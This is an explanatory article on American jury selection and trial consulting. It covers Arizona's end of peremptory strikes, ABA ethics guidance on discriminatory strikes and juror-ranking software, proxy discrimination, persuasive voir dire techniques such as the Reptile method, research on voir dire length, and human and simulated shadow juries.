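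Lawyers in Arizona can now remove a juror only by agreement with the other side or by convincing the judge that the juror probably cannot be fair. Opponents of this rule worried that biased jurors would avoid removal by promising to be impartial. The court responded by telling judges to give lawyers enough time for questioning and to encourage written questionnaires. It also advised judges not to coax jurors into saying they can set their opinions aside. Consultants' juror profiles are therefore still useful, but mainly for deciding what to ask and how to argue.

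Abolishing peremptory strikes leaves challenges for cause in place, and these can also exclude people unfairly, as when prosecutors in New Jersey removed F.G. Abolition also prevents strikes that have nothing to do with race or sex. Marc Osborn, a lobbyist for insurers, complained to Arizona lawmakers that his side could not remove four "furries," people who dress up as animals, from a civil jury. That strike would have been lawful under *Batson*.

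Osborn was supporting a bill to restore each party's four strikes in civil suits. The House passed it, and BillTrack50's last recorded action was its transfer to the Senate on April 23, 2025. It does not appear to have become law. Arizona's chief justice, Ann Scott Timmer, argued that trial procedure is for the courts to decide, so any such law would probably have ended up before her own court. *Justice system actors' perceptions of the elimination of peremptory challenges in Arizona* (Spohn, Salerno and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 195 people and found that judges and lawyers differed significantly in their support for the ban.

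### Following a consultant's or a program's advice

In most of the country, lawyers still have strikes and often use them on someone else's advice. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 8.4(g) makes it professional misconduct to discriminate in the practice of law, with an exception for "legitimate" advocacy. In Formal Opinion 517, on discriminatory strikes, the association's ethics committee concluded that an unlawful strike can never be legitimate advocacy, even if it would help the client.

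The committee also decided that the rule adds no new forbidden grounds to jury selection. The rule names age, disability, marital status and socioeconomic status along with race and sex, but a lawyer may strike jurors on those grounds wherever other law allows it, so the same strike could be acceptable in one state and misconduct in another.

A strike is misconduct only if the lawyer "knows or reasonably should know" that it is unlawful. A lawyer "reasonably should know" what a reasonably careful and competent lawyer would have found out. A judge's finding that a strike violated *Batson* does not by itself prove misconduct. According to the ABA Journal, disciplinary cases require stronger proof and give the lawyer a chance to explain the strike more fully.

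A lawyer must refuse a client's instruction to strike women from the jury. If advice looks discriminatory but comes with neutral reasons, the lawyer has to ask questions, according to passages from the ABA opinion reproduced in Ethics Alarms' *The ABA Doubles Down On An Unethical SCOTUS Ruling* (2025), a blog post attacking the opinion. Suppose a hospital's consultant recommends striking five women because they said that doctors hide their mistakes. The lawyer may accept the advice and repeat the reason to the judge if men who said the same are also on the list. If the consultant wants to keep those men, a careful lawyer would recognize the reason as a pretext and would have to reject the advice.

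The committee treated software similarly. It imagined a program that ranks jurors partly by race or sex, without the lawyer's knowledge, and supplies neutral-sounding reasons for its rankings. It thought a lawyer who followed those rankings could conceivably violate *Batson* without meaning to. Lawyers should therefore learn in general terms how a program works before using it. As the Daily Record's *Ethical Jury Selection in the AI Era* (2025) summarizes the advice, they should avoid a program if they have reason to believe it recommends unlawful strikes. *Navigating Jury Selection Ethics* (Blazejewski, 2025) adds that a lawyer who can't assess a program may consult an expert who can.

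*Batson* applies everywhere, but the opinion is advisory, and a lawyer faces discipline under Rule 8.4(g) only in a state that has adopted some version of that rule.

### Discrimination by proxy

A general understanding of a program may not reveal discrimination if the program relies on a proxy, a trait that is more common in one group than in another. In a hypothetical pool of 100 people, 30 belong to group A and 70 to group B. Sixty percent of A and 20 percent of B have some trait, such as living in a certain part of town, and a lawyer wants to remove everyone who has it.

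| | Group A | Group B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| People with the trait | 18 | 14 | 56% |
| People left | 12 | 56 | 18% |

Group A makes up 30 percent of the pool but 56 percent of the people removed. Real lawyers have far fewer strikes, so the effect on any one jury is smaller. If a lawyer had three strikes and used them all on people with the trait, the other side struck nobody, and the replacements were random, the average number of Group A members on a jury of twelve would fall from 3.6 to 2.8.

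The trait may be sensible to consider if people who have it vote differently from other members of their own group, because it then reveals something about them as individuals. But it can look useful even when it only indicates group membership. Suppose 70 percent of A and 40 percent of B favor the plaintiff, and the trait makes no difference within either group. Then 57 percent of the people with the trait favor the plaintiff, compared with 45 percent of those without it. A program trained without data on group membership would learn to rate people with the trait as worse jurors for the defense. If the program also had each person's group, the trait would add nothing to its predictions.

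Hiding race from a program therefore does not prevent this kind of discrimination, and it makes the problem harder to detect. To check for it, someone has to run the program on people whose race is known, compare how often it recommends striking each group, and test whether its predictions are accurate within each group. No seller of juror-scoring software appears to have published such a test.

*Batson* is badly suited to the problem. Judges often detect a pretext by noticing that a lawyer struck black jurors for a trait and kept white jurors who shared it. A program that applies the trait to everyone never creates that inconsistency. In the example, the lawyer could truthfully point to 14 people from group B who had the same trait and were also on the removal list. In *J.E.B.* the Supreme Court suggested that a lawyer could lawfully strike every nurse, even though most nurses were women,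 as long as the job was the real reason.

The state rules are more likely to block a strike based on a proxy. Judges in Washington may consider whether a reason is disproportionately associated with a race, and a trait held by 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of another plainly could be. California presumes a strike is invalid if the reason is that the juror works in a field where a protected group is overrepresented, so the lawyer who struck the nurses would have to overcome that presumption.

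The juror-prediction study by Murthy and colleagues shows how hard it can be to tell whether an algorithm is using a proxy for race. Adding race did not make their algorithms more accurate, perhaps because it made no difference once the algorithms included people's beliefs. But some of those beliefs were about race itself, so the answers may already have contained much of the information that race would have added.

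## Jury questioning designed to persuade

Voir dire gives lawyers the information they use to strike jurors, and it is also their first chance to talk to the people who will decide the case. A report from the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, distinguishes between the probative function of voir dire, which is to learn about jurors, and its didactic function, which is to teach them something. Only the first fits the official purpose of finding bias, but many lawyers want both.

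Guides for trial lawyers disagree about how much lawyers can teach jurors during voir dire. Plaintiff Magazine's *The bias beneath*, written for lawyers who bring sexual assault suits, suggests using voir dire to explore norms that "may reshape jurors' thinking about standards of conduct," though it warns that deep beliefs are hard to shift. The *2026 Voir Dire College Materials* tell defense lawyers not to try to change anyone's values at this stage.

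### How a question can create a leaning

The best experimental evidence that questions can influence jurors comes from death penalty cases. Courts in these cases ask prospective jurors whether they could ever vote for a death sentence and remove those who could not. *On the Selection of Capital Juries* (Haney, 1984) tested whether hearing these questions changes the people who remain.

Haney randomly assigned 67 California adults, all eligible for a death penalty jury, to watch one of two videos of jury selection in a murder case. Experienced trial lawyers played the judge and the attorneys, and neither group heard any evidence. The videos were identical except that one included half an hour of questions about the death penalty.

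| Viewers' response | With death penalty questions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of guilt of first-degree murder (0–100) | 46.7 | 36.2 |
| Likelihood of conviction for something (0–100) | 65.3 | 51.6 |
| Chose death when told to assume a conviction and a previous murder | 20 of 35 | 7 of 32 |

A companion article, *Examining Death Qualification* (Haney, 1984), offers two explanations. People tend to judge an event as more likely after imagining it, because it comes to mind more easily. Jurors may also infer from the long discussion of punishment that the judge and lawyers expect a conviction. In courtroom transcripts, judges and lawyers slip from "if" to "when" as they describe the sentencing stage.

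Haney's 1984 result shows that questioning can create a leaning before the evidence starts, but that leaning may not decide the verdict. A later experiment with 198 students in San Diego varied the strength of the evidence, the brutality of the crime and whether the students had seen death penalty questioning. Their decisions depended almost entirely on the evidence. Haney also did not test questions that a lawyer had written to persuade.

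### Promises, weaknesses, figures and friendliness

One common technique is to get jurors to commit publicly to a position. A plaintiff's lawyer might ask, "If you learn that the driver was texting, will you hold the trucking company responsible?" A juror who has said yes in front of fifty strangers may be reluctant to vote the other way, because people tend to bring their beliefs into line with what they have said and done. *Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* (Phalen, Bettis and colleagues, 2025) traces this tendency through several psychological theories.

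Lawyers also disclose weaknesses in their case early, with questions such as "My client had two beers that evening. Does anyone feel they couldn't listen to the rest of his case?" Anyone who says yes may be removable for cause, and everyone else gets used to the bad news. Edward Burkley and Darshon Anderson, psychologists writing in The Jury Expert, recommend a related technique called inoculation. People who hear a weak version of an argument, and have time to reject it, tend to resist the stronger version later. This is awkward to do in voir dire, because the lawyer can raise the damaging point but is not supposed to argue against it. Chris Dominic, a trial consultant who responded to their article, warns that the technique can also draw attention to the opponent's theme.

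In a suit for money, a lawyer may ask prospective jurors, "If the evidence supported it, could you award $10 million?" The question relies on anchoring, the tendency of people making an uncertain estimate to stay close to a number they have just heard. *Empirical Analysis of Juries in Tort Cases* explains how experimenters can isolate the effect by changing only the amount the lawyer requests. Mock jurors generally award more when a lawyer asks for more. But the lawyer in these experiments usually makes the request during the trial, so they are weaker evidence about a number mentioned days earlier, in jury selection. A figure can also hold an award down, as may have happened when the MCI mock jury heard $100 million and awarded exactly that.

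Some questions mainly build rapport. "What do you like about being a nurse?" may reveal little about bias, but it lets the lawyer listen and seem likable. *Harmonizing Legal Ethics Rules with Advocacy Norms* (Ciolino, 2023) describes lawyers who dress down, put on an "aw-shucks" manner or take off their wedding rings for the jury. Trial manuals teach that jurors who trust a lawyer are more likely to believe the lawyer's witnesses.

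The evidence for some rapport techniques comes from settings unlike a courtroom. Burkley and Anderson suggest copying jurors' gestures, and cite an experiment in which people who subtly copied others' gestures were over four times more likely to make a sale. They add that this works only one-on-one and only if the other person does not notice. A lawyer in voir dire usually faces dozens of people who know that persuasion is the lawyer's job. Burkley and Anderson acknowledge that most of the research they draw on was done in laboratories, and that only courtroom studies could show whether the techniques work in court.

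### The Reptile method

The most famous of these techniques comes from *Reptile*, a 2009 manual for plaintiffs' lawyers by David Ball, a trial consultant, and Don Keenan, a lawyer. It advises them to present the defendant's conduct as a danger to the whole community, so that jurors will protect themselves and their families by finding against the defendant. *Recognizing and Defeating the Reptile* (Derr, 2016) gives the formula as "Safety Rule + Danger = Reptile."

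A lawyer gets prospective jurors to endorse a broad safety rule and say whom it protects, and later shows that the defendant broke it. The lawyer might ask, "Why do hospitals have safety rules, and who could get hurt if a doctor ignores them?" In a 2013 malpractice trial in Utah, the plaintiffs' lawyer reminded a prospective juror that they had said such rules also keep "other people" from injury. Two doctors facing a similar suit in Massachusetts quoted the exchange in *Defendants Cloe F. Shelton, M.D., Anthony Caravello, M.D.'s Motion in Limine*, a request to keep the method out of their trial.

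Ball and Keenan based the method on the neuroscientist Paul MacLean's theory that humans have a "reptilian" part of the brain that controls instincts such as aggression. Abraham's *Shadow Tort Law* (2022) calls the theory open to question, and most neuroscientists now reject it. The method could still work by provoking anger and disgust toward the defendant. Phalen and colleagues found that mock jurors who felt more of these emotions agreed more with the plaintiff's evidence, even on points unrelated to the defendant's behavior, and more often found the defendant liable. However, the researchers measured the emotions after the verdict, so the verdict may have influenced them.

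Abraham found no reliable evidence that the method helps plaintiffs or that it doesn't. It is popular anyway. Abraham quotes one plaintiffs' lawyer's boast that "The Reptile always wins," and found a used copy of the out-of-print manual on sale for $1,232. Kanasky's *Debunking Reptile Theory* reports that the manual's authors claim nearly $5 billion in settlements and awards. That total means little without an estimate of what the same lawyers would have won by other methods. Defense lawyers' alarm is not much better evidence, because many of them publish and teach ways to beat the Reptile.

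### What short questioning misses

Judges could prevent much of this persuasion by asking prospective jurors a few neutral questions themselves, but they would miss a lot of bias. The best evidence comes from *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation* (Salerno, Campbell and colleagues, 2021), which reports three online experiments with 2,041 mock jurors.

Each participant read one of three cases based on real lawsuits. One concerned a doctor who missed a torn aorta, another an insurer accused of refusing to pay in bad faith, and the third a genetic testing company that failed to warn a pregnant woman about cystic fibrosis. Before the participants read the case, the researchers randomly assigned them to no voir dire, a minimal version or an extended one. The minimal questions covered previous legal experience and asked people to identify their own biases.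 The extended questions asked about specific attitudes toward lawsuits, the types of parties involved and the law.

Answers to the minimal questions did not predict verdicts or awards, but most answers to the extended questions did. *An Empirical Examination of Civil Voir Dire* (Campbell, Salerno and colleagues, 2020), a longer paper by the same team, gives more detail. The table combines figures from Holland & Hart's *Treat Truncated Voir Dire as Useless*, a consultant's summary of that paper, and from an interview with three of the researchers on the podcast The Fred Files.

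| | Minimal questions | Extended questions |
|---|---|---|
| Variation in verdicts explained | 0.6% | 20% |
| Variation in damage awards explained | 2% | 19% |
| Jurors identified as potentially excludable | Under 2% | 42% |

Part of the gap is expected because a longer list of questions gives a statistical model more data. But the extended questions were also far more specific, and earlier research on juror profiling likewise found that beliefs predict verdicts better than backgrounds do. The 42 percent figure deserves more caution because it depends on the researchers' view of which answers suggest trouble following the law, and few judges would dismiss that much of a panel.

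Campbell and colleagues conclude that jurors' existing biases hurt both sides but favor civil defendants overall. According to a review of the longer paper on Jotwell, where law professors recommend new scholarship, the jurors who might not follow the law awarded $852,932 less on average than participants generally. People who opposed paying for harms such as pain were also more than twice as likely to find for the defendant, although their view of damages should not affect their decision about who was at fault. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore have a financial reason to want longer questioning, even if they never use it to persuade.

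### Promises to be fair

When a prospective juror admits to a bias, judges often ask whether the person can set it aside and follow the law. Lawyers call this rehabilitation. A juror who says yes usually survives the challenge for cause. Salerno and colleagues randomly assigned some mock jurors to watch a video of a judge asking this question, with wording based on what real judges say.

Only 11 people, about 1 percent of those asked, said no, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The rest promised to be fair and reported feeling less biased, but their attitudes influenced their verdicts and awards just as much as attitudes did among people who never saw the judge. A judge who relies on such a promise may therefore keep a biased juror who has become more confident of being fair.

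This result is also a reason to doubt the lawyers' technique of getting commitments. The judge's question asked for a promise, and almost everyone gave it, but the promise had no detectable effect on their decisions. People might be more likely to keep a promise made aloud to a room full of people than one made by clicking on a screen, and more likely to keep a promise about one specific fact than a general promise to be fair. But lawyers who use the technique are assuming this, without support from the experiment.

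Real courtrooms may make jurors even less candid. The Jury Expert's *The Ubiquitous Practice of Prehabilitation Leads Prospective Jurors to Conceal Their Biases* (2014) argues that jurors feel pressure to give the "right" answers in front of a judge, an armed deputy and a roomful of lawyers. "Prehabilitation" means urging prospective jurors to be fair before they have admitted any bias. A juror who has just heard the judge praise impartiality may be embarrassed to admit a prejudice.

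### Who asks the questions

Federal rules let the judge decide whether to question prospective jurors personally or leave it to the lawyers. A judge who does the questioning must let the lawyers ask or submit any further questions the judge considers proper. According to Holland & Hart, most federal courts and many state courts rely on limited questioning by the judge. Campbell and colleagues report that jury selection can take a week in some states and 20 minutes in others.

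California gives lawyers much more freedom to question jurors. Under its Code of Civil Procedure, judges in civil cases should permit "liberal and probing examination" to discover bias. *Voir Dire is Not a Popularity Content* (Ravipudi, 2025) cites this passage in arguing that jurors need time before they will admit to a leaning. The same law forbids questions whose dominant purpose is to indoctrinate jurors or precondition them to a particular result.

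In 2024 Maryland adopted a rule for a pilot program of longer voir dire, including questioning by lawyers. The Daily Record's *The ethics of jury selection* (2025) reports that the state's supreme court planned to consider extending the program by six months, with the aim of letting lawyers ask questions that help them decide which prospective jurors to strike.

When only the judge asks questions, lawyers lose the chance to build rapport with jurors and introduce their themes, but the judge's questions can still be suggestive. In Haney's transcripts, some judges implied that a sentencing stage was coming, and jurors may take a hint from a judge more seriously than one from a lawyer.

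### Questions that commit a juror to a result

Texas lets lawyers question jurors but restricts what it calls commitment questions. The leading case began when a defense lawyer wanted to ask prospective jurors whether they would presume a driver guilty merely for refusing a breath test. The trial judge did not allow the question. In 2001 the state's highest criminal court agreed with the trial judge by five votes to four. Keller (2001), in *Standefer v. State*, wrote the majority opinion, which established a test with three steps:

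1. Decide whether the question asks jurors to resolve an issue, or refuse to resolve it, in a certain way after learning a particular fact. If it doesn't, it is not a commitment question.
2. If it does, ask whether one of the possible answers would justify removing the juror for cause. If none would, the question is improper.
3. If one would, check that the question includes only the facts needed to find that out.

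A lawyer may therefore ask whether jurors can follow the law, as the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2013) notes, because a juror who can't may be removed. A court would probably not allow the question about the texting driver, because it asks for a verdict based on one fact and a juror may lawfully answer either way.

The test still leaves room for persuasion. In *Wingo v. State* (Womack, 2006), the same court considered the trial of a San Antonio police officer for falsifying an offense report. The prosecutor had asked a prospective juror whether there was anything wrong with particular conduct, and the court ruled that this was not an improper commitment question. The prosecutor did not ask for a verdict, but the question could lead a juror to condemn aloud the kind of act at issue before hearing any evidence.

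The test can also block useful questions. One Texas appeals court disallowed a question about whether jurors' verdict would be affected by the victim being two weeks old, although some people probably could not judge such a case calmly. In *Standefer v. State*, Judge Johnson wrote for the four dissenters that trying to draw a bright line only "muddies the issue." Judge Meyers later complained in *Barajas v. State* that the court was rejecting a question as too vague after years of objecting to questions with too much detail.

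### Motions against the Reptile

Defense lawyers often ask the judge before trial to ban Reptile tactics. Their main legal argument is that the method misstates negligence, which requires reasonable care rather than perfect safety. Abraham explains the point with a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose a $50,000 safety device would prevent a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $10 million injury. The expected loss is $10,000, so by this formula it is not negligent to do without the device. Jurors who have agreed during voir dire that safety always comes first might think otherwise.

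However, standard jury instructions weaken the defense argument because they tell jurors to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done, not to apply Hand's formula. Abraham points out that jurors could sometimes decide that such a person would have put safety first. *The Reptile Theory* (2022), a survey of court decisions, goes further and argues that safety rules are already part of ordinary negligence law.

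Judges have split over the method. Bexis (2019), writing on a blog for lawyers who defend drug and device makers, quotes an order that excluded it "including during voir dire," although the plaintiff had not opposed this part of the request. Winston & Strawn's *Combating Reptilian Tactics* describes a 2023 Florida case in which the judge barred questions about the general safety of the community after the defendants pointed to a pattern of such questions earlier in the suit.

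Other judges will not ban a whole strategy. The court in *Starling v. Walmart Inc* barred lawyers from asking jurors to put themselves in a party's place, known as a "golden rule" argument, but rejected a request to ban "reptile" tactics because the request was overly broad and undefined. A federal judge in Nevada denied a similar request in *Aidini v. Costco Wholesale Corporation* (Gordon, 2017), noting that reasonable care depends partly on what the community requires. In *Leffew v. Robbins Express LLC* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Georgia left the defendants to object to specific statements at trial.

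Higher courts have done little to settle the disagreement. Abraham found only three appellate decisions since 2009 that ruled directly on Reptile tactics. Trial judges rarely write opinions about voir dire questions, and appeals courts usually defer to their decisions, so lawyers have little reason to appeal.

### One question, two effects

Judges cannot easily separate questions that uncover bias from questions that plant an idea, because the same question can do both. Suppose a lawyer asks 40 people whether they could award $10 million, and one says she would never award that much, whatever the evidence. Her answer gives the lawyer grounds to remove her for cause, but the other 39 have now heard the figure. If the judge forbids the question, none of them hears the figure, but she may end up on the jury.

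California bans questions whose dominant purpose is improper, so the judge must decide what the lawyer was trying to do, much as *Batson* requires for strikes. A lawyer can nearly always say that a question was meant to reveal bias, and the question may well have revealed some. Texas avoids this problem by looking at the possible answers, but a question that passes the Texas test can still influence everyone who hears it.

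Courts can instead limit how many jurors hear a lawyer's questions. In Texas death penalty cases, either side may ask to question each juror apart from the rest of the panel, according to the House Research Organization's *SB 1011*, an analysis for state legislators. This takes too long for most trials. Written questionnaires are faster, and they let a judge remove loaded wording in advance. Judicature, a journal for judges, supports them but calls them only a starting point, because lawyers need to follow up on the answers.

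Follow-up questions can mislead the lawyers who ask them. In two studies, lawyers and law students wrote questions to test a theory about a prospective juror and then drew conclusions from hypothetical answers. Researchers compared these conclusions with what probability theory implied and found that the participants' choice of questions had biased their conclusions.

The mock jurors in the experiments by Salerno and colleagues took part online, so no lawyer could win them over in person. The results therefore strongly support asking jurors detailed questions about their attitudes, but give much weaker support for having lawyers ask those questions aloud.

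## Shadow juries: feedback while the trial is running

After the jurors take their oath, the lawyers can't ask them anything until the trial is over. They may go weeks without learning whether any juror understood an engineer's testimony or believed a nurse's. Lawyers can instead get feedback from a shadow jury, a group of paid stand-ins who hear what the real jurors hear and tell a consultant each day what they made of it.

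### One day in court

In the trade-press report *Shadow juries*, Hsieh writes that a consultant typically lines up about 30 candidate shadow jurors before the trial. Once the court has seated the jury, the consultant picks the candidates who best match the jurors in age, income, sex and race. Some lawyers hire one shadow juror for each real juror. *You and your shadow jury can make beautiful music together* (Campanini, 2013) recommends only three to six, because a bigger group is conspicuous in a small courtroom and takes too long to interview every evening.

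The stand-ins follow the same rules as jurors, so they may not discuss the case, look it up or read news about it. They sit apart from one another in the public seats. When the judge sends the jury out to hear a legal argument, the consultant takes the stand-ins into the hallway, since they might otherwise hear about evidence that the jury never will. These arguments can take up a third of a trial, according to U.S. Legal Support's *Are remote shadow juries the future of jury research?*

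As in many mock trials, the consultant does not tell the shadow jurors which side is paying. To keep this secret, the consultant avoids the lawyers during the day. Two consultants warn in The Jury Expert that a slight nod from the lawyers' table can reveal it.

After court each day, the consultant interviews each shadow juror separately or gives them a short questionnaire. In an Indiana malpractice trial described in The Indiana Lawyer's *‘Shadow’ jurors outside the box*, the questions included which fact had mattered most that day and which side each witness had helped. Schwartz (2007), in *The Shadow Knows*, suggests asking what the shadow jurors wish someone had asked a witness. Consultants may also ask how the shadow jurors would vote if the trial ended that day and how likable they found the lawyers. The lawyers get a report that night or early the next morning.

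The lawyers then have a few hours to act on the feedback. If one expert failed to get a point across, the next can explain it again with a better chart. In a 2008 sex discrimination trial, shadow jurors did not believe what the plaintiff's witnesses said they had seen and heard. The defense lawyer, John Koepke, told Hsieh that he therefore built his closing argument around those witnesses' credibility, and he won. A sudden change of manner can puzzle the real jury, so Schwartz advises lawyers to write two versions of an important cross-examination in advance and plan how to move from one to the other.

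To get reactions minute by minute, some consultants give shadow jurors small dials to turn from "cold" to "hot" as they listen. A member of the trial team watches the results live. In 2007, Schwartz put the price at $3,000 a day or more.

### The $78.5 million verdict

The most striking success in Hsieh's report is a Pennsylvania suit against two doctors and a hospital over a baby's birth injury. The plaintiffs' lawyers hired twelve shadow jurors, and a consultant interviewed them during each lunch break. The shadow jurors kept returning to a piece of evidence that the lawyers had not considered their strongest. The lawyers refocused their questions on it and had new graphics made mid-trial. The jury awarded the mother and child $78.5 million.

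The case was tried only once, so nobody can tell whether the new graphics increased the award. Daniel Weinstock, the plaintiffs' lawyer, already thought the case was strong enough to attract settlement offers during the trial, and he hired the shadow jury mainly to help him decide whether to turn down an eight-figure sum. Judging the method would also require counting the losses, but a lawyer who rearranged a case on a shadow jury's advice and then lost has little reason to tell a reporter, and the consultant has even less.

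The shadow jury also returned a verdict. It awarded more than the real jury and took only an hour or two, while the real jurors spent 15 hours on damages. Weinstock suspected that the shadow jurors felt they were playing with Monopoly money. Their award could have misled him on the question he had hired them to answer, because a plaintiff's lawyer who expects too large an award may refuse a good settlement offer.

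### How closely a stand-in can match a juror

Most consultants who sell shadow juries advise against using them as forecasts. Schwartz calls the results "suggestive, rather than predictive." The two consultants in The Jury Expert think a trial has too many variables for anyone to measure how well a shadow jury predicts. They say their own shadow juries have usually agreed with the real jury, but give no figures. Agreement is also likely when the evidence is lopsided. If 80 percent of people would find for the plaintiff after hearing a case, two people picked at random would agree 68 percent of the time.

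Demographic matching improves on chance much less than one might expect. Suppose a case splits people evenly, and a juror and a stand-in who share certain traits each have a probability p of favoring the plaintiff. They agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Averaged over everyone in the pool, this becomes

(1 + R²) / 2

where R² is the share of the variance in verdicts that the traits explain. The estimate of 2 percent for demographics comes from the research on juror profiling, and the 20 percent for detailed attitude questions from Campbell and colleagues' work on voir dire.

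| Traits used for matching | Variance explained | Chance that juror and stand-in agree |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 50% |
| Demographics | 2% | 51% |
| Detailed attitudes | 20% | 60% |

In its advertising page *Shadow Jury*, Magna Legal Services, which ran the Pennsylvania panel, now promises to match jurors' attitudes and life experiences as well as their demographics. That should help, but a short voir dire may not reveal what the real jurors think. Campanini notes that even the demographics can be guesswork where judges allow almost no questioning. Consultants may have to infer the rest, and Murthy and colleagues report mixed evidence that consultants' judgment beats simple baselines.

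Few people can spend two to five weeks in a courtroom at short notice, so shadow jurors in long trials are mostly retirees, homemakers and parents whose children have left home. They usually don't deliberate, so the lawyer doesn't learn how one forceful juror might win over the others. The daily interviews may also make it harder for shadow jurors to change their minds, for example after telling a consultant five evenings in a row that a surgeon was careless. The Jury Expert advises consultants to watch for this.

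No one seems to have published a controlled test of whether shadow juries forecast verdicts or improve results. Zeisel and Diamond had stand-ins watch whole trials in Chicago, but they were studying how lawyers strike prospective jurors. In South Korea, the supreme court and Seoul National University set up shadow juries for research, and no party paid for them. *Diversity, Dialogue, and Deliberation* (Woo and Levinson, 2017) analyzed videos of 32 of these juries in 19 real criminal cases to learn what makes deliberation go well. It found that deliberation went better when jurors shared the talking more evenly, and worse when a jury was more mixed in age and sex.

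One Korean case shows how much a small panel's verdict can depend on chance. A reporter who served on a shadow jury described its vote in The Asia Business Daily's *After 9 Hours of Heated Debate, Majority Verdict "Guilty"*. On a charge of special assault, six of the eleven shadow jurors voted to acquit, three to convict, and two to convict of ordinary assault only. The panel also found the defendant guilty of insult, and the court's decision was similar. If a lawyer had hired five of those eleven at random, the probability that a majority would have favored some kind of assault conviction was 39 percent.

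A better test would be to run shadow juries in many trials and give the lawyers the daily reports in a randomly chosen half. The trials without reports would show how well shadow jurors forecast a verdict when nobody acts on their comments. Comparing the two halves would show whether the reports help. Clients are unlikely to volunteer, since half would pay for reports their lawyers never saw.

Until someone runs such a test, shadow juries, like small mock juries, seem more useful for catching confusion than for predicting votes. If a shadow juror misunderstands an expert, the lawyers can explain the point again, with little risk even if all the real jurors understood it the first time.

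### Costs, and cheaper substitutes

Campanini put the pay for each shadow juror in 2013 at $100 to $250 a day, plus a bonus for staying to the end. David Graeven, a consultant in San Francisco, told Hsieh that a shadow jury costs $8,000 to $15,000 a week in total. At that rate, one for a four-week trial would cost $32,000 to $60,000. That is less than a tenth of 1 percent of $78.5 million, but out of proportion in an ordinary suit. Lawyers with smaller budgets can pay one consultant to watch the trial alone, though a professional is a poor substitute for people who know nothing about the case.

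Shadow juries could be cheaper to run when trials moved online during the pandemic. An article on JD Supra from that period recommended that shadow jurors watch a one-way video feed together in a conference room, where someone could make sure they paid attention. A short delay in the feed would let the consultant pause for comments and skip dead time. Lawyers could also hire a panel for only the opening statements or one witness. The article also proposed showing shadow jurors extra information to help decide whether to introduce it in court, which would let lawyers test evidence the real jury had not yet heard.

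In 2022, the consulting firm DecisionQuest ran what was apparently the first remote shadow jury, according to U.S. Legal Support. Eight people logged in from home every night to watch that day's testimony, edited to remove anything the real jury had not heard. Two remote jurors cost about as much as one who had to come to court. The firm wanted to hear as much criticism as possible, so it included a couple of people whom its juror profile marked as hostile to its client, and they did turn out to be hostile.

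After the verdict, two of the six real jurors agreed to an interview. They had apparently led the opposing sides in the jury room, and by the firm's account they had reacted to the witnesses and lawyers much as the shadow jurors had. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the firm was checking its own work and most of the jurors did not take part. Remote panels need a video feed, which many courtrooms don't provide.

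The newest substitute uses no people. In July 2026 the software company ExposeIQ announced a "Virtual Mirror Jury," a simulation meant to reflect the personalities and group dynamics of the seated jurors. Its chief executive, Joseph Terp, presents it as a way to test arguments on "the specific personalities on the panel," according to Bennett (2026), in *Joseph Terp ExposeIQ launch tests 2026 Auto Accident Attorney strategy*.

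A human shadow jury can comment only on what has already happened in court, unless the lawyers arrange a separate session. A simulated one could react to twenty drafts of a closing argument overnight. Using one is also a more direct form of targeted persuasion, because the lawyers would be tuning their words to models of particular jurors. But its advice could be wrong, because the profile may misdescribe the juror or the model may misjudge how such a person would react. ExposeIQ says that licensed professionals check the output, and they can catch absurd answers, but they can't know what a particular juror is thinking.

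The company does not appear to have published a test against real juries, and tests of simulated mock juries give reason for caution. In the Nashville contest, human and simulated mock juries both favored the defendant, but their damages figures differed widely, according to For The Defense, a magazine for defense lawyers. When asked what they would award if they had to award damages, the humans named a little over $50,000, while the simulation's figure was $200,000. A lawyer using the simulation to set a settlement offer could have offered far too much.

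A simulation that works from a transcript also misses how a witness looks and sounds. A critic quoted by UNC Hussman, the University of North Carolina's journalism school, raised this objection to the university's demonstration with three chatbot jurors. The objection matters even more for a shadow jury, because lawyers hire one largely to find out whether a witness seemed believable.

### A practice that few courts have addressed

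American trials are generally open to the public, and no general rule bars spectators from accepting money to watch. In the Indiana malpractice case, the defense lawyer, Norris Cunningham, told the judge about his six shadow jurors minutes before opening statements. The plaintiffs' lawyer objected that he had never heard of such a thing and wanted an assurance that the shadow jurors would not mix with the real ones. Judge Michael Gotsch let them stay, noting that anyone can attend a trial in open court. The parties settled during the trial, so no appeals court reviewed his decision, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

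There seems to be no published appellate decision or standing order specifically about shadow juries. A ban would also be hard to draft. Scott Kyrouac, then head of an Indiana defense lawyers' group, told The Indiana Lawyer that attorneys already ask relatives and co-workers to watch a trial and tell them how it is going. He still urged caution, because shadow verdicts that regularly differed from real ones could weaken public faith in juries.

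Judges can restrict shadow juries through their general control of the courtroom. A local rule of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Indiana, for example, lets judges issue special orders on where spectators sit and how they behave. Such an order can interfere with a shadow jury even if it doesn't mention one. In a criminal case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2022) told spectators to stay in their seats until the court recessed. Under that order, shadow jurors would have had to sit through any arguments the judge heard after sending the real jury out.

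The same order barred spectators from using any recording function on their devices. A dial differs because it only registers a reaction. Schwartz asked Nancy Gertner, then a federal judge in Massachusetts, whether she would allow dials. She said she would if they were inconspicuous and the jury did not know that anyone was shadowing it. She was answering a consultant informally, and another judge could refuse.

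Contact with real jurors is the clearest legal danger, because shadow jurors work for one side and lawyers may not communicate privately with the jury, even through someone else. A juror's conversation with a shadow juror nearly derailed a 2009 trial involving the accounting firm Ernst & Young, according to The Jury Expert. The two were apparently friends. Consultants can reduce the risk by checking whether any shadow juror knows a real one, but they have little time, since they choose the final shadow panel only after the court has seated the jury. Dismissed shadow jurors can also cause trouble. In 2010 one man protested his firing outside a federal courthouse, holding up flyers and telling people his story.

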